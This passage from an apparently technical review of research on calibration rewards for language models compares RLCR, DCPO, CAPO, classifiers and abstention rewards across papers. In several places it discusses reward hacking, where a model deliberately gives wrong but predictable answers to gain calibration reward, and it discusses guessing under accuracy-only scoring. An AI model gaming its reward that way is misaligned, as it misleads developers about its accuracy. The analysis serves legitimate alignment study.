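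ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, which still looks good, but the Brier score rose from 0.21 to 0.23, almost the level of a constant forecast equal to the model's average accuracy. On this test set, the analysis therefore accounts for most of RLCR's advantage over that constant forecast. But the analysis helps little without the reward. The correctness-only model wrote 224 tokens when asked for the same analysis, and its ECE was still 0.34.

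Stating confidence as a bare number adds almost nothing to the length of a response. Ma and colleagues used their own method to train a model to state its confidence without a written analysis, and its mathematics answers averaged 1,292 tokens, compared with 1,300 after correctness-only training. A written analysis also matters less to the token budget when the solution itself is a thousand tokens long.

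Higher accuracy may partly make up for RLCR's extra tokens if the developer samples several answers to each question. Damani and colleagues found that a majority vote over RLCR's answers became more accurate with more samples, and that weighting each vote by its stated confidence worked better than counting votes equally. All the votes came from the RLCR model, so it is unclear whether a correctness-only model would do as well with the same number of tokens. A correctness-only model could write between two and three HotpotQA answers with the tokens RLCR uses for one.

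### Questions unlike the training data

After training on HotpotQA, RLCR was more accurate than correctness-only training on six other datasets, averaging 56.2% against 53.9%. Almost all of the difference comes from two mathematics datasets, MATH-500 and GSM8K, where RLCR led by 6.8 and 6.2 points. On the other four, the gap ranged from −1.4 to +2.0 points. The untrained model scored 46.8% on MATH-500, compared with 45.4% for RLCR and 38.6% for correctness-only training, so both kinds of training lowered accuracy there, RLCR by much less. Correctness-only training may have lowered it more because training on short factual answers taught the model to reason too briefly, but Damani and colleagues did not test this.

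The result reversed with training on mathematics. RLCR averaged 50.9% accuracy on five datasets without mathematics problems, compared with 52.5% for correctness-only training. RLCR was 3.2 points behind on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 questions about obscure facts, a gap too large to attribute to the choice of questions. It was also 6.7 points behind on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, but 2.7 points ahead on TriviaQA. Together, the two experiments do not show that RLCR generally helps or harms accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

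RLCR improved calibration on unfamiliar questions, but calibration remained poor. After HotpotQA training, the average ECE on the six other datasets was 0.21 for RLCR and 0.46 for correctness-only training, and the average Brier scores were also 0.21 and 0.46. RLCR's Brier score was better than the 0.246 from forecasting 56.2% for every question, but worse than the score of about 0.17 from using RLCR's accuracy on each dataset as the forecast for every question in it. This suggests that the model's confidence only partly tracked which datasets were hard.

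The RLCR model was overconfident on some datasets and underconfident on others. On SimpleQA, it was right 12.1% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34, mostly from overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91.3% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30, mostly from underconfidence. The model trained only for correctness had an ECE of just 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, but Damani and colleagues point out that it states high confidence on everything, and nearly all its answers on this dataset happened to be right.

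The largest drop on unfamiliar questions came from a variant with a warm-up phase. RLCR's written analyses in mathematics had been generic, so Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 of the base model's solutions, paired with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and then ran RLCR as before. Accuracy on mathematics was 72.2% and calibration was the best of any method they tried, but accuracy on the five unfamiliar datasets fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

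The model often worked out the correct answer and then put an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. The researchers found this by reading its outputs, having first suspected that it had lost knowledge. They added one line to the prompt telling the model not to put arbitrary numbers there on non-mathematical questions, and accuracy rose to 49.8%. That recovered 6.0 of the 8.7 points separating this variant from correctness-only training. A drop in measured accuracy can therefore come from the way a model fills in its answer, and reading a few dozen outputs may be enough to find out.

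### Larger losses on harder problems

Ma and colleagues compare RLCR with their own method, which applies the calibration reward only to the part of the output that states the confidence. Qwen3-8B averaged 56.5% on five mathematics benchmarks with RLCR and 60.8% with their method, a difference of 4.3 percentage points that they report as 4.3%. The more useful comparison here is with correctness-only training, which averaged 60.4%, or 57.4% when the prompt also asked for a confidence level.

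| Benchmark | Untrained | Correctness-only | Correctness-only, asked for confidence | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.7% | 90.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 63.2% | 76.1% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| AMC 2024 | 49.4% | 63.9% | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 27.5% | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 29.2% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Average | 49.0% | 60.4% | 57.4% | 56.5% |

About three-quarters of the 3.9-point average loss comes from the two AIME sets, while the gap on MATH-500 was only 0.2 points. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 9.7-point gap on the 2024 set amounts to about three problems. Ma and colleagues sampled answers several times to reduce noise, but that doesn't make up for having so few problems.

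Their other experiments make it harder to dismiss the loss as chance. With Qwen3-14B, the largest model in any of these comparisons, RLCR scored lower than correctness-only training on all five benchmarks and averaged 59.8% against 64.3%. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 28.8% on MATH-500 against 36.3%, and that 7.5-point gap is larger than the choice of 500 problems would normally produce. RLCR also scored 5.3 and 3.0 points lower on two versions of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and 1.3 points lower on the easier HumanEval+.

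Tan and colleagues found a much larger loss with a different safe reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on DeepMath-103K, a set of challenging mathematics problems, with each of their reward schemes. The table gives accuracy for six of the schemes and the lowest reward each gives a wrong answer, which the model receives when it states 100% confidence.

| Reward | Lowest reward | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | Big-Math, hard |
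|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0 | 53.1% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| Overconfidence-4 | −0.6 | 53.2% | 41.7% | 31.7% |
| Log score, weight 1/ln 202 | −1.0 | 53.3% | 42.6% | 31.4% |
| RLCR | −1.0 | 51.1% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Underconfidence-4 | −1.7 | 49.5% | 39.1% | 32.8% |
| Brier-log hybrid | −4.3 | 33.1% | 29.2% | 31.7% |

RLCR lost about 2 points of accuracy on DeepMath, and the hybrid lost 20 on easy problems and 13 on hard ones. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under the safe rewards as largely similar to correctness-only training, which fits the other rewards but not the hybrid on DeepMath. The hybrid's loss doesn't look deliberate, because a model failing on purpose would do so mainly on hard problems, and accuracy fell more on easy ones.

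The size of the penalty for confident mistakes is a more likely cause. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on answers that are right half the time. Lowering its confidence to 94% raises its expected reward by about 0.009 under RLCR and 0.081 under the hybrid. Early in training, when the model is still overconfident, the hybrid therefore gives it a much stronger incentive to lower its confidence, and the reward for a single answer can vary by more than 5. This variation may obscure what the model could learn about solving the problem. But the hybrid did little harm on Big-Math, where the same penalties applied, so the size of the penalty can only be part of the explanation.

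### Why the results disagree

The choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement. Qwen3-8B appears in both sets of experiments, and with RLCR it lost 0.9 points of accuracy on HotpotQA and 3.9 on competition mathematics. Mathematics as a subject doesn't explain it either, since both Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues found little loss after training on Big-Math.

The confidence prompt doesn't excuse RLCR's lower accuracy, because a model can evidently learn to answer such a prompt without losing accuracy. Ma and colleagues' own method also trained with the prompt and reached 60.8%. Asking their correctness-only model for a confidence did lower its average accuracy by 3.0 points, with no calibration reward involved. When both models are asked for a confidence, RLCR trails the correctness-only model by only 0.9 points, the same gap as on HotpotQA, but only RLCR had trained with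 that prompt.

Problem difficulty could explain part of the evidence, because RLCR gives a model less incentive to improve on questions it usually gets wrong, which would slow learning on hard problems. In Ma and colleagues' results, RLCR achieved nearly all of the available improvement on MATH-500 but only about a third of it on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose by 5.3 points instead of 15.0. Tan and colleagues' results support this explanation less. Their model got about 32% of the hard Big-Math problems right, which is roughly Qwen3-8B's range on AIME, but it lost only 1.1 points with RLCR. On DeepMath, RLCR lost about as much accuracy on easy problems as on hard ones.

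Some of the difference may come from how each team implemented the method. Tan and colleagues, like Damani and colleagues, left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, while Ma and colleagues describe the algorithm with it. If Ma and colleagues kept the division for RLCR, confidence would have had a much stronger influence on the text of the solutions. For example, if all eight answers to a question are wrong, and seven state 90% confidence while one states 80%, correctness-only training gives every answer an advantage of zero. RLCR without the division gives the less confident answer an advantage of about 0.15. With the division, that answer gets 2.65, the same as the only right answer in a group of eight would get under correctness-only training. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the whole response, including the faulty solution. This would happen most often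 on hard problems, where entire groups fail.

Grading errors could also contribute to the lost accuracy. Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, after finding that grading errors could make training on mathematics unstable. Ma and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR and described no such filter. When a grader wrongly rejects a correct answer, the model's reward falls by 1 under correctness-only training, but by 1.8 under RLCR if the model stated 90% confidence. The same rate of grading errors therefore adds more noise to RLCR than to correctness-only training on the questions the model knows best. Tan and colleagues had a related problem on DeepMath with another of their models, Qwen3-4B, which often produced output in an invalid format. This affected both its accuracy and its measured calibration.

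The groups also stopped training at different points. Damani and colleagues went through their data once. Ma and colleagues compared every method after 120 steps, when RLCR may not yet have caught up or may already have passed its best. Results in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) make the second possibility plausible. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with RLCR on about 17,000 mathematics problems for 1,500 steps, saved it every 300 steps, and kept the version with the highest average reward on MATH-500. The best version came from step 600, after little more than one pass through the problems, and the next 900 steps brought no improvement. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the best version came from step 800 of 1,000.

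Choosing a version by its average reward doesn't protect accuracy, even at a safe weight. The average RLCR reward is accuracy minus the Brier score. The HotpotQA model, with 62.1% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.21, earns about 0.41. A later version with 60% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.18 would earn 0.42, so a developer who looked only at the reward would keep it and lose about two points of accuracy. Longer training would help if the model was learning slowly on hard problems, and stopping sooner would help if accuracy peaked early in the run. Plotting accuracy and the Brier score separately throughout the run would show which of the two applies.

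## Keeping the two training signals from interfering

A joint reward can have the right optimum and still train a model badly. Training moves towards the optimum in small steps, each based on a few sampled answers, and GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A mathematics answer may be 1,300 tokens long, with only a handful stating the confidence, so a reward for calibration mostly changes the solution text.

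Suppose a model gives four answers to one question, and each earns an RLCR reward. If the algorithm subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, each answer's advantage is the sum of a correctness part and a calibration part.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Correctness part | Calibration part | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Right | 10% | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
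| Wrong | 10% | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Wrong | 90% | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

The second answer gives a correct solution but states a confidence of 10%, which is far too low. All of its tokens share the total of +0.1, so training gives the correct solution almost no credit and makes the 10% slightly more likely.

Some of this interference averages out over many answers. If the model states its confidence after answering, the stated confidence can't change whether the answer is right, so the correctness reward adds only noise to the training of the confidence tokens. But the calibration reward has a lasting effect on the solution, because some solutions have more predictable outcomes than others. That effect is the −kp(1 − p) term in the expected reward, and it is why the calibration weight has a limit.

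### Whether overconfidence forces a conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that the two signals conflict for a more fundamental reason than noise. Their proposition applies to a single question on which the model is overconfident, meaning that its average confidence q̄ is above its accuracy p, and it assumes that right answers come with higher confidence than wrong ones. Under these conditions, they claim, the training direction that raises accuracy always works against calibration.

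In the proof, when training shifts probability towards right answers, accuracy rises in proportion to the variance of correctness, p(1 − p). Average confidence rises in proportion to the covariance between correctness and confidence, which is positive by assumption. An already overconfident model therefore becomes even more confident.

But its accuracy has risen too. The calibration objective in the proposition compares average confidence with accuracy, and both change during training. The proof in the appendix differentiates only the confidence and holds accuracy fixed. (At this step it cites a third assumption, but the proposition lists only two.)

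Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and states 90% confidence in its right answers and 80% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 84%, which is 44 points too high. If training raises its accuracy to 50% and changes nothing else, its average confidence rises to 85% and the gap shrinks to 35 points, so better accuracy alone has improved calibration.

The same holds in general if the objective is the squared gap, (q̄ − p)². Keeping the missing term, the inner product between the two training directions is

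2(q̄ − p)[p(1 − p) − Cov],

where Cov is the covariance between correctness and confidence. Cov equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average confidence on right answers and on wrong ones. That difference can't exceed 1, so the bracket is never negative. For an overconfident model the two directions agree.

The proposition describes a real risk if the target stays fixed while the model trains. The model can lower its average confidence by producing fewer high-confidence answers, which are more often right. RLCR scores each answer against its own outcome instead of a fixed target, so the useful test is whether the Brier part of the reward favours right answers or wrong ones.

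Under RLCR, a right answer earns 2q more reward than a wrong one given with the same stated confidence q. Correctness contributes 1 to this difference and the Brier term contributes 2q − 1. The two rewards agree at 90% confidence, where the Brier term is 0.8 higher for the right answer, but conflict at 10%, where it is 0.8 higher for the wrong one. When confidence varies between answers, the rewards conflict only if right answers have a larger average Brier penalty than wrong ones.

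The two rewards therefore need not conflict in an overconfident model. If a model states 90% confidence on everything, both signals push it in the same direction. They can still conflict if an overconfident model's stated confidence is low, for example if it states 40% on questions it gets right 10% of the time. The conflict is strongest when a model honestly states very low confidence on very hard questions. At a safe weight, the conflict weakens the total incentive but can't reverse it.

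This fits the experiments better than the proposition does. Damani and colleagues started from a model with an ECE of 0.53 on HotpotQA, and both the correctness and calibration rewards rose smoothly during training. In Ma and colleagues' results, RLCR lost the most accuracy on the AIME sets, where a calibrated model would usually have to state a confidence below 50%. The accuracy losses that Ma and colleagues measured are still valid, but overconfidence is not a convincing explanation for them.

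### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes interference worse because it discards the size of the differences in reward. In the earlier example of eight wrong answers, this could strengthen a faulty solution just because its stated confidence was slightly lower. The division can also weaken a correct solution for the same reason. Suppose all eight answers are right, with a stated confidence of 95% for seven and 90% for the other. The less confident answer gets an advantage of about −0.007 without the division and −2.65 with it.

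The division also shrinks large differences, which is how it caused overconfidence in Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiment. Damani and colleagues removed the division because they thought this might help the model learn from examples with extreme miscalibration. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) removed it because earlier work had found that the estimated advantages are unbiased without it.

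A developer might instead normalise the correctness reward and the calibration reward separately and then add them, so that neither dominates. On hard questions this can cancel the incentive to be right. Suppose one of eight answers is right and all eight state 10% confidence. The correctness reward gives the right answer a normalised advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. At 10% confidence the right answer has the larger Brier penalty, so the Brier reward gives it −2.65 and each wrong one +0.38, and the two advantages sum to zero for every answer.

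The two rewards cancel in the same way whenever all the answers state the same confidence and it is below 50%. Adding the raw rewards would have preserved the incentive to answer correctly, since RLCR gives 0.19 to the right answer in this example and −0.01 to the others. Normalising each reward first makes the effective calibration weight vary between questions, so the limit of k = 1 no longer protects accuracy. This particular problem goes away if each reward also applies only to its own tokens.

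### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues do this in decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO). For each question, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The model writes eight responses. Each contains a solution and a final answer, then a marker, then a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. The solution earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The confidence earns minus its distance from a target. The target is halfway between the answer's own outcome (1 or 0) and the share of the eight answers that are right. A response in the wrong format incurs a penalty of 1.
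4. The algorithm normalises the two rewards separately within the group.
5. The correctness advantage applies only to the solution tokens, and the confidence advantage only to the confidence tokens.

The last step, masking, removes the noise that the correctness reward would add to confidence training. It also removes the limit on the calibration weight, because a deliberately wrong solution no longer earns any reward for being predictable.

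On the five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO matched the accuracy of correctness-only training, while RLCR lost accuracy. DCPO's ECE was 0.128, only slightly better than RLCR's 0.139. DCPO was better than RLCR at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.82 on the small AIME 2024 test. The pattern was similar for Qwen3-14B, where DCPO averaged 64.5% and correctness-only training 64.3%, and on three programming benchmarks, where the averages were 51.5% and 51.4%.

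Ma and colleagues also tested DCPO without the separation. Accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258. This is good evidence that masking helps when the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, but it doesn't show how much masking would add to a version of RLCR without that division.

Damani and colleagues tested masking in a different way. They took a model that had finished correctness-only training on HotpotQA and trained it further on the Brier reward alone. When they applied this reward to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero, and the model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. When they used masking to apply it only to the written analysis and the confidence, accuracy was 62.0%, only slightly lower than before this extra training.

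The resulting confidence was not very useful. Its ECE was 0.08, but its AUROC was 0.53 and its Brier score 0.24, about what the model would get by stating its average accuracy every time. RLCR did better on all three measures at almost the same accuracy.

The two groups disagree about whether separation helps calibration. Damani and colleagues suggest that training on both rewards together may give signals that reinforce each other, the opposite of what Ma and colleagues propose. Damani and colleagues also suggest that the correctness-only model was a bad starting point, perhaps because its outputs had become less varied. This second explanation would reconcile the results, since DCPO trains the solution and the confidence together from the start. Running RLCR with and without the mask, from the same starting model, would show whether separation helps.

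Masking doesn't isolate the two skills completely. The same network produces the solution and the confidence, so an update to the confidence tokens also changes the weights that produce solutions. DCPO's results hint at this, since average accuracy ranged from 58.7% to 61.1% when only the confidence target changed and masking stayed in place.

### Using the group's accuracy as the target

The target matters because a single outcome says little about a probability. For a question that the model gets right half the time, one outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of eight outcomes has the same mean and a standard deviation of about 0.18. GRPO already samples the eight answers, so this steadier target costs nothing extra. (Ma and colleagues prove that the group target removes the noise entirely, but only by assuming that the group's accuracy equals the true probability.)

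The drawback is that every answer to a question gets the same target, even if the model could distinguish better solutions from worse ones. DCPO's mixed target is a compromise. The table gives average accuracy and ECE for different shares of group accuracy in the target.

| Share of group accuracy in the target | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (own outcome only) | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 59.4% | 0.130 |
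| 0.5 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| 0.75 | 61.1% | 0.167 |
| 1 (group accuracy only) | 60.5% | 0.209 |

Accuracy is mostly higher when the confidence target gives more weight to the group's outcomes, which fits the idea that noisy confidence targets disturb the solutions through the shared parameters. Ma and colleagues also found that the size of the training updates fluctuated strongly under RLCR and under the version of DCPO that uses only each response's own outcome, but much less under standard DCPO. Both versions of DCPO use masking, so the steadier updates come from the difference in targets.

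DCPO's confidence reward uses the plain distance from the target instead of the squared distance, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time but can't tell its right solutions from its wrong ones. With the halfway target, a right answer has a target of about 0.85 and a wrong one about 0.35. Because right answers are more common, the average distance is smallest at a stated confidence of 0.85, even though the calibrated confidence is 0.70. On a question with 30% accuracy, the best report is about 0.15. Using squared distances would fix this, making the best reports 0.70 and 0.30. The theorem that Ma and colleagues give for DCPO assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they trained with.

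By this reasoning, the target with group accuracy alone should have given the best calibration, since it has no such bias. It did on MATH-500, with an ECE of 0.038 compared with 0.049 for the mixed target, but on AIME 2025 its ECE was much worse, at 0.433 compared with 0.130. The bias may help on very hard problems because it lowers confidence on questions the model usually gets wrong, which would offset overconfidence on problems harder than those in training. If so, DCPO's low average ECE depends partly on the difficulty of the tests.

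### Raising the calibration weight during training

Masking works only if the confidence has its own tokens. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, measure confidence by how often a model's answers agree, so every word of an answer can affect the confidence. They try to limit interference by changing the calibration weight during training.

To measure confidence, they sample 16 answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing. Confidence is exp(−H), where H is the semantic entropy, meaning the entropy of the groups' shares of the 16 answers. If all the answers agree, confidence is 1. If three-quarters agree and the rest split evenly between two other answers, it is 0.48.

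During training, the model writes eight answers to each question, and a judge compares them in pairs. For each answer, a is the share of the other seven that agree with it. The calibration reward is a if the answer is right and 1 − a if it is wrong, so agreement raises the reward for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. The joint reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus k times the calibration reward. The weight k rises from 0.8 to 1.2 along an S-shaped curve.

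The calibration reward can't raise a low accuracy by itself. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on this reward alone, the model's accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3% within 2,000 examples. They therefore weight correctness more heavily at first, then calibration more heavily as right answers become common.

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, right answers may never have become common enough to earn more than unique wrong ones. A right answer that matches none of the other seven earns 1, and a wrong answer that matches none of them earns k. At k = 1.2 the wrong answer earns more, so the limit on a safe weight is again 1. If two of the eight answers are right and match, each earns 1.17, which is still less than 1.2. At least three of the eight must be right for a right answer to earn more than a unique wrong one. The trained Llama model averaged 27% on HotpotQA, which was run without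 the supporting paragraphs, so a unique wrong answer probably still earned more on many questions when training ended.

Correctness-only training reached 30.8%, so the joint reward achieved about two-thirds of the possible gain. With Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the joint reward lost only about one point. Averaged over HotpotQA and three question sets the models had not trained on, its accuracy was within two points of correctness-only training for all three models.

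Calibration improved a great deal. Llama's average ECE over the same four datasets was 0.108, compared with 0.186 after correctness-only training and 0.163 after RLCR. Its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.77 and 0.70. The comparison with RLCR is uneven because the RLCR model generated one answer with a stated confidence, while the new method used 16 answers. Grouping those answers also takes up to 120 pairwise judgments per question. Replacing the judge with a simple measure of word overlap left average ECE almost unchanged, but for two of the three models, AUROC fell by 0.13 or more on questions with sentence-length answers.

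Changing the weight during training made little difference to final calibration. With Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, final ECE was 0.115 for the S-shaped schedule, 0.118 for a constant weight and 0.125 for a straight-line increase, compared with about 0.30 before training. The constant weight improved calibration fastest at first. These results give developers little reason to prefer a schedule, although one that starts much closer to zero might still help. A schedule for the Brier score could end at a weight of 1 and stay safe throughout.

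### Training the decision token directly

In many applications, the model chooses from a fixed list, such as A to D or "safe" and "unsafe". The probability of the token that names the choice can serve as the confidence, so the model doesn't need to write any extra text. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found that correctness-only training leaves this probability close to 1 whether or not the choice is right.

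They looked for the cause in two experiments with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the first, they sampled 64 answers per question from the untrained models. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the answers, the decision token had a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of the answers a model already produces, so it had almost no answers with a moderate decision-token probability to strengthen.

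The second experiment replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different choice. The choice changed in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new token was again almost certain. The token seems to copy the conclusion of the reasoning, and its probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to a choice, not any doubts the model might have about the reasoning.

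Yaldiz and colleagues address this by setting the GRPO advantage to zero on the decision token and training that token with a separate loss. The target puts all the probability on the choice if it is right and spreads the probability evenly over the options if it is wrong. They avoid a harsher target because the token might then contradict the reasoning before it. They trained on only 500 examples per task and gave the new loss a weight of 0.001.

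The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model. Supervised training here means training the model to output the correct choice without reasoning first. OpenBookQA and XSTest are tests of the models on unfamiliar data.

| Dataset | Accuracy, supervised | Accuracy, correctness-only | Accuracy, new loss | ECE, supervised | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
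| CommonsenseQA | 79.1% | 81.8% | 79.2% | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.129 |
| OpenBookQA | 89.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.019 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 87.5% | 89.0% | 89.6% | 0.053 | 0.110 | 0.071 |
| XSTest | 86.2% | 87.8% | 87.6% | 0.083 | 0.122 | 0.089 |

Yaldiz and colleagues describe the differences in accuracy as marginal. That is fair for most of the results, but on CommonsenseQA the new loss lowered accuracy by 2.7 points at this size and by 1.4 points with the 8-billion-parameter model. On that dataset, the smaller model was no more accurate than with supervised training, and it was less well calibrated. On the other three datasets, the new loss kept the accuracy of reinforcement learning and removed much of the overconfidence.

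The choice of target leaves some overconfidence even if training works perfectly. Suppose a model chooses among n options, is right with probability p, and can't tell which of its choices are right. The loss is then lowest when the token's probability equals the average target, p + (1 − p)/n, which is higher than p. With two labels and 90% accuracy, the model would give its choices a probability of 95%. On OpenAI Moderation, with two labels and 89.6% accuracy, this bias is about 0.05, and the measured ECE was 0.071. A developer could use the formula to correct for the bias afterwards, at least on familiar data.

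### Advantages that depend on confidence

Wang and colleagues' calibration-aware policy optimization (CAPO) keeps correctness as the only reward and uses confidence to weight each answer. Confidence here is the average log-probability of the tokens in a response.

They start by reinterpreting GRPO. Without the division by the standard deviation, its update is equivalent to widening the gap in log-probability between the right and wrong answer in every such pair. Each pair counts equally, even if the right answer is already far ahead. Their theorem shows that improving this objective doesn't guarantee that more pairs end up in the right order. It doesn't prove that the ordering must get worse, but in their experiments it steadily did during GRPO training, while accuracy improved.

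CAPO pairs right answers with wrong ones and gives more weight to pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher log-probability. If d is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, the pair's weight is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(d/τ)), where τ controls how sharply the weight changes with d. At τ = 0.1, this expression is 0.88 when the wrong answer leads by 0.2 and 0.12 when the right answer leads by 0.2. An answer's advantage is the sum of the weights of its pairs, positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong.

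Confidence changes the size of an answer's advantage but never its sign. A wrong answer can't gain from this calculation, so there is no calibration weight that could be set too high. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the group contains no pairs of right and wrong answers and has no effect, as in correctness-only training.

CAPO also ignores some answers that may give misleading training signals. It uses the model from before training to calculate how probable each response is. It then drops right answers with very low probability, which are probably lucky guesses, and wrong answers with very high probability, which are probably near misses. The cut-offs are roughly the lower and upper quartiles.

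With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Wang and colleagues report that CAPO improved calibration by up to 15% over GRPO at comparable or better accuracy. They measured calibration by computing the AUROC among answers to the same question, then averaging over questions. This measure suits a developer who samples several answers and wants to pick the best. It doesn't test whether confidence scores show which questions the model is likely to get wrong, which a user who sees only one answer to each question needs to know. A developer would also have to use questions with known answers to convert average log-probability into a probability of being correct.

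### Fitting a separate classifier afterwards

The surest way to protect accuracy is to leave the trained model unchanged and fit a second model to predict whether each answer is right. Damani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter classifiers on the questions, the solutions from the model trained only for correctness, and the grades for those solutions. One classifier minimised the log score and another the Brier score. They also fitted a linear probe, a much simpler predictor that uses the answering model's final internal state. The table compares these methods with RLCR and the masked variant after training on HotpotQA.

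| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | Brier, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Masked variant | 62.0% | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Classifier, log score | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Classifier, Brier score | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

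The two large classifiers do much worse than RLCR on the six unfamiliar datasets. Their Brier scores there are worse than 0.25, the score from always giving the model's average accuracy as its confidence. RLCR's advantage is much smaller after training on mathematics. In that case, RLCR has an AUROC of 0.60 on unfamiliar questions and the Brier classifier has 0.57, while both have a Brier score of 0.28.

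Damani and colleagues offer three possible reasons for RLCR's better results on unfamiliar questions. The written analysis may help, the confidence has to keep adapting as the model's accuracy improves, and a single network can use what it learned about solving a problem to judge the solution. They didn't test these explanations against each other. If the third is right, sharing a network between the two tasks has benefits as well as the risk of interference.

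Ma and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, although their classifier was weaker. They fitted a small three-layer network to the token probabilities in each response, and it had an average AUROC of 0.575 on mathematics. They infer that reinforcement learning had distorted the model's internal representations too much for a later fix. But the classifier's inputs were only output probabilities, not internal representations. Multiplying the same model's token probabilities together gave an AUROC of 0.749 without a classifier, so the network evidently failed to use information in those probabilities.

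A smaller classifier would take less compute to run, and it may be enough if it is given more text. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on either the correctness-only model's solutions or RLCR's responses with the stated confidence removed. The largest classifier did about equally well with either, but the two smaller ones did better with RLCR's responses, which include a written analysis of what might be wrong.

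## Rewarding abstention instead of a stated probability

A confidence score still leaves someone to decide whether to use the answer. A developer can instead train the model to make that decision, by rewarding it for declining. The usual reward has three outcomes: 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, with t between 0 and 1. Arora and colleagues extend this to agents, where abstaining becomes a fallback such as undoing changes or handing the task to another model. (They write c for t, which would clash with the outcome c in the joint reward.)

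An answer with a chance p of being right earns p on average and abstaining earns t, so the model does best by answering when p is above t and abstaining when it is below. Subtracting t from all three rewards and dividing by 1 − t doesn't change which choice is better. The rewards become 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, the same scores as in the quiz from which Tan and colleagues build their safe rewards. Rewards of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 for abstaining are therefore equivalent to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer.

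If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, both versions give identical advantages. Without the division, the penalty version's advantages are 1/(1 − t) times as large, which is 10 times at t = 0.9. A developer who switches versions may then need a different learning rate.

The incentive resembles the one behind confidence reward hacking, and t = 0.5 gives the same cut-off as a calibration weight of k = 2. But here the developer wants the model to abstain on questions below the cut-off, and the model does so openly.

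### Why accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess at hard exam questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that the incentive to guess under correctness-only training also exists under any evaluation that scores every response 1 or 0 and gives abstentions 0. Abstaining is never the best response under such an evaluation, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

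Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential evaluations and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives very little. Evaluations don't train a model directly, but they can still shape it because developers use the scores to choose data, algorithms and models. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, so a ranking by accuracy puts it first. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got over three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors.

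Training on more text reduces the need to abstain but doesn't remove it. In a simplified model of arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that if a language model trained only to predict text has calibrated text probabilities, its error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to decline those questions, but only if declining earns more reward than guessing.

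Their remedy is an open rubric, which includes the scoring rule in the question, for example that abstaining earns 75% credit. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large.

### How the fallback crowds out the task

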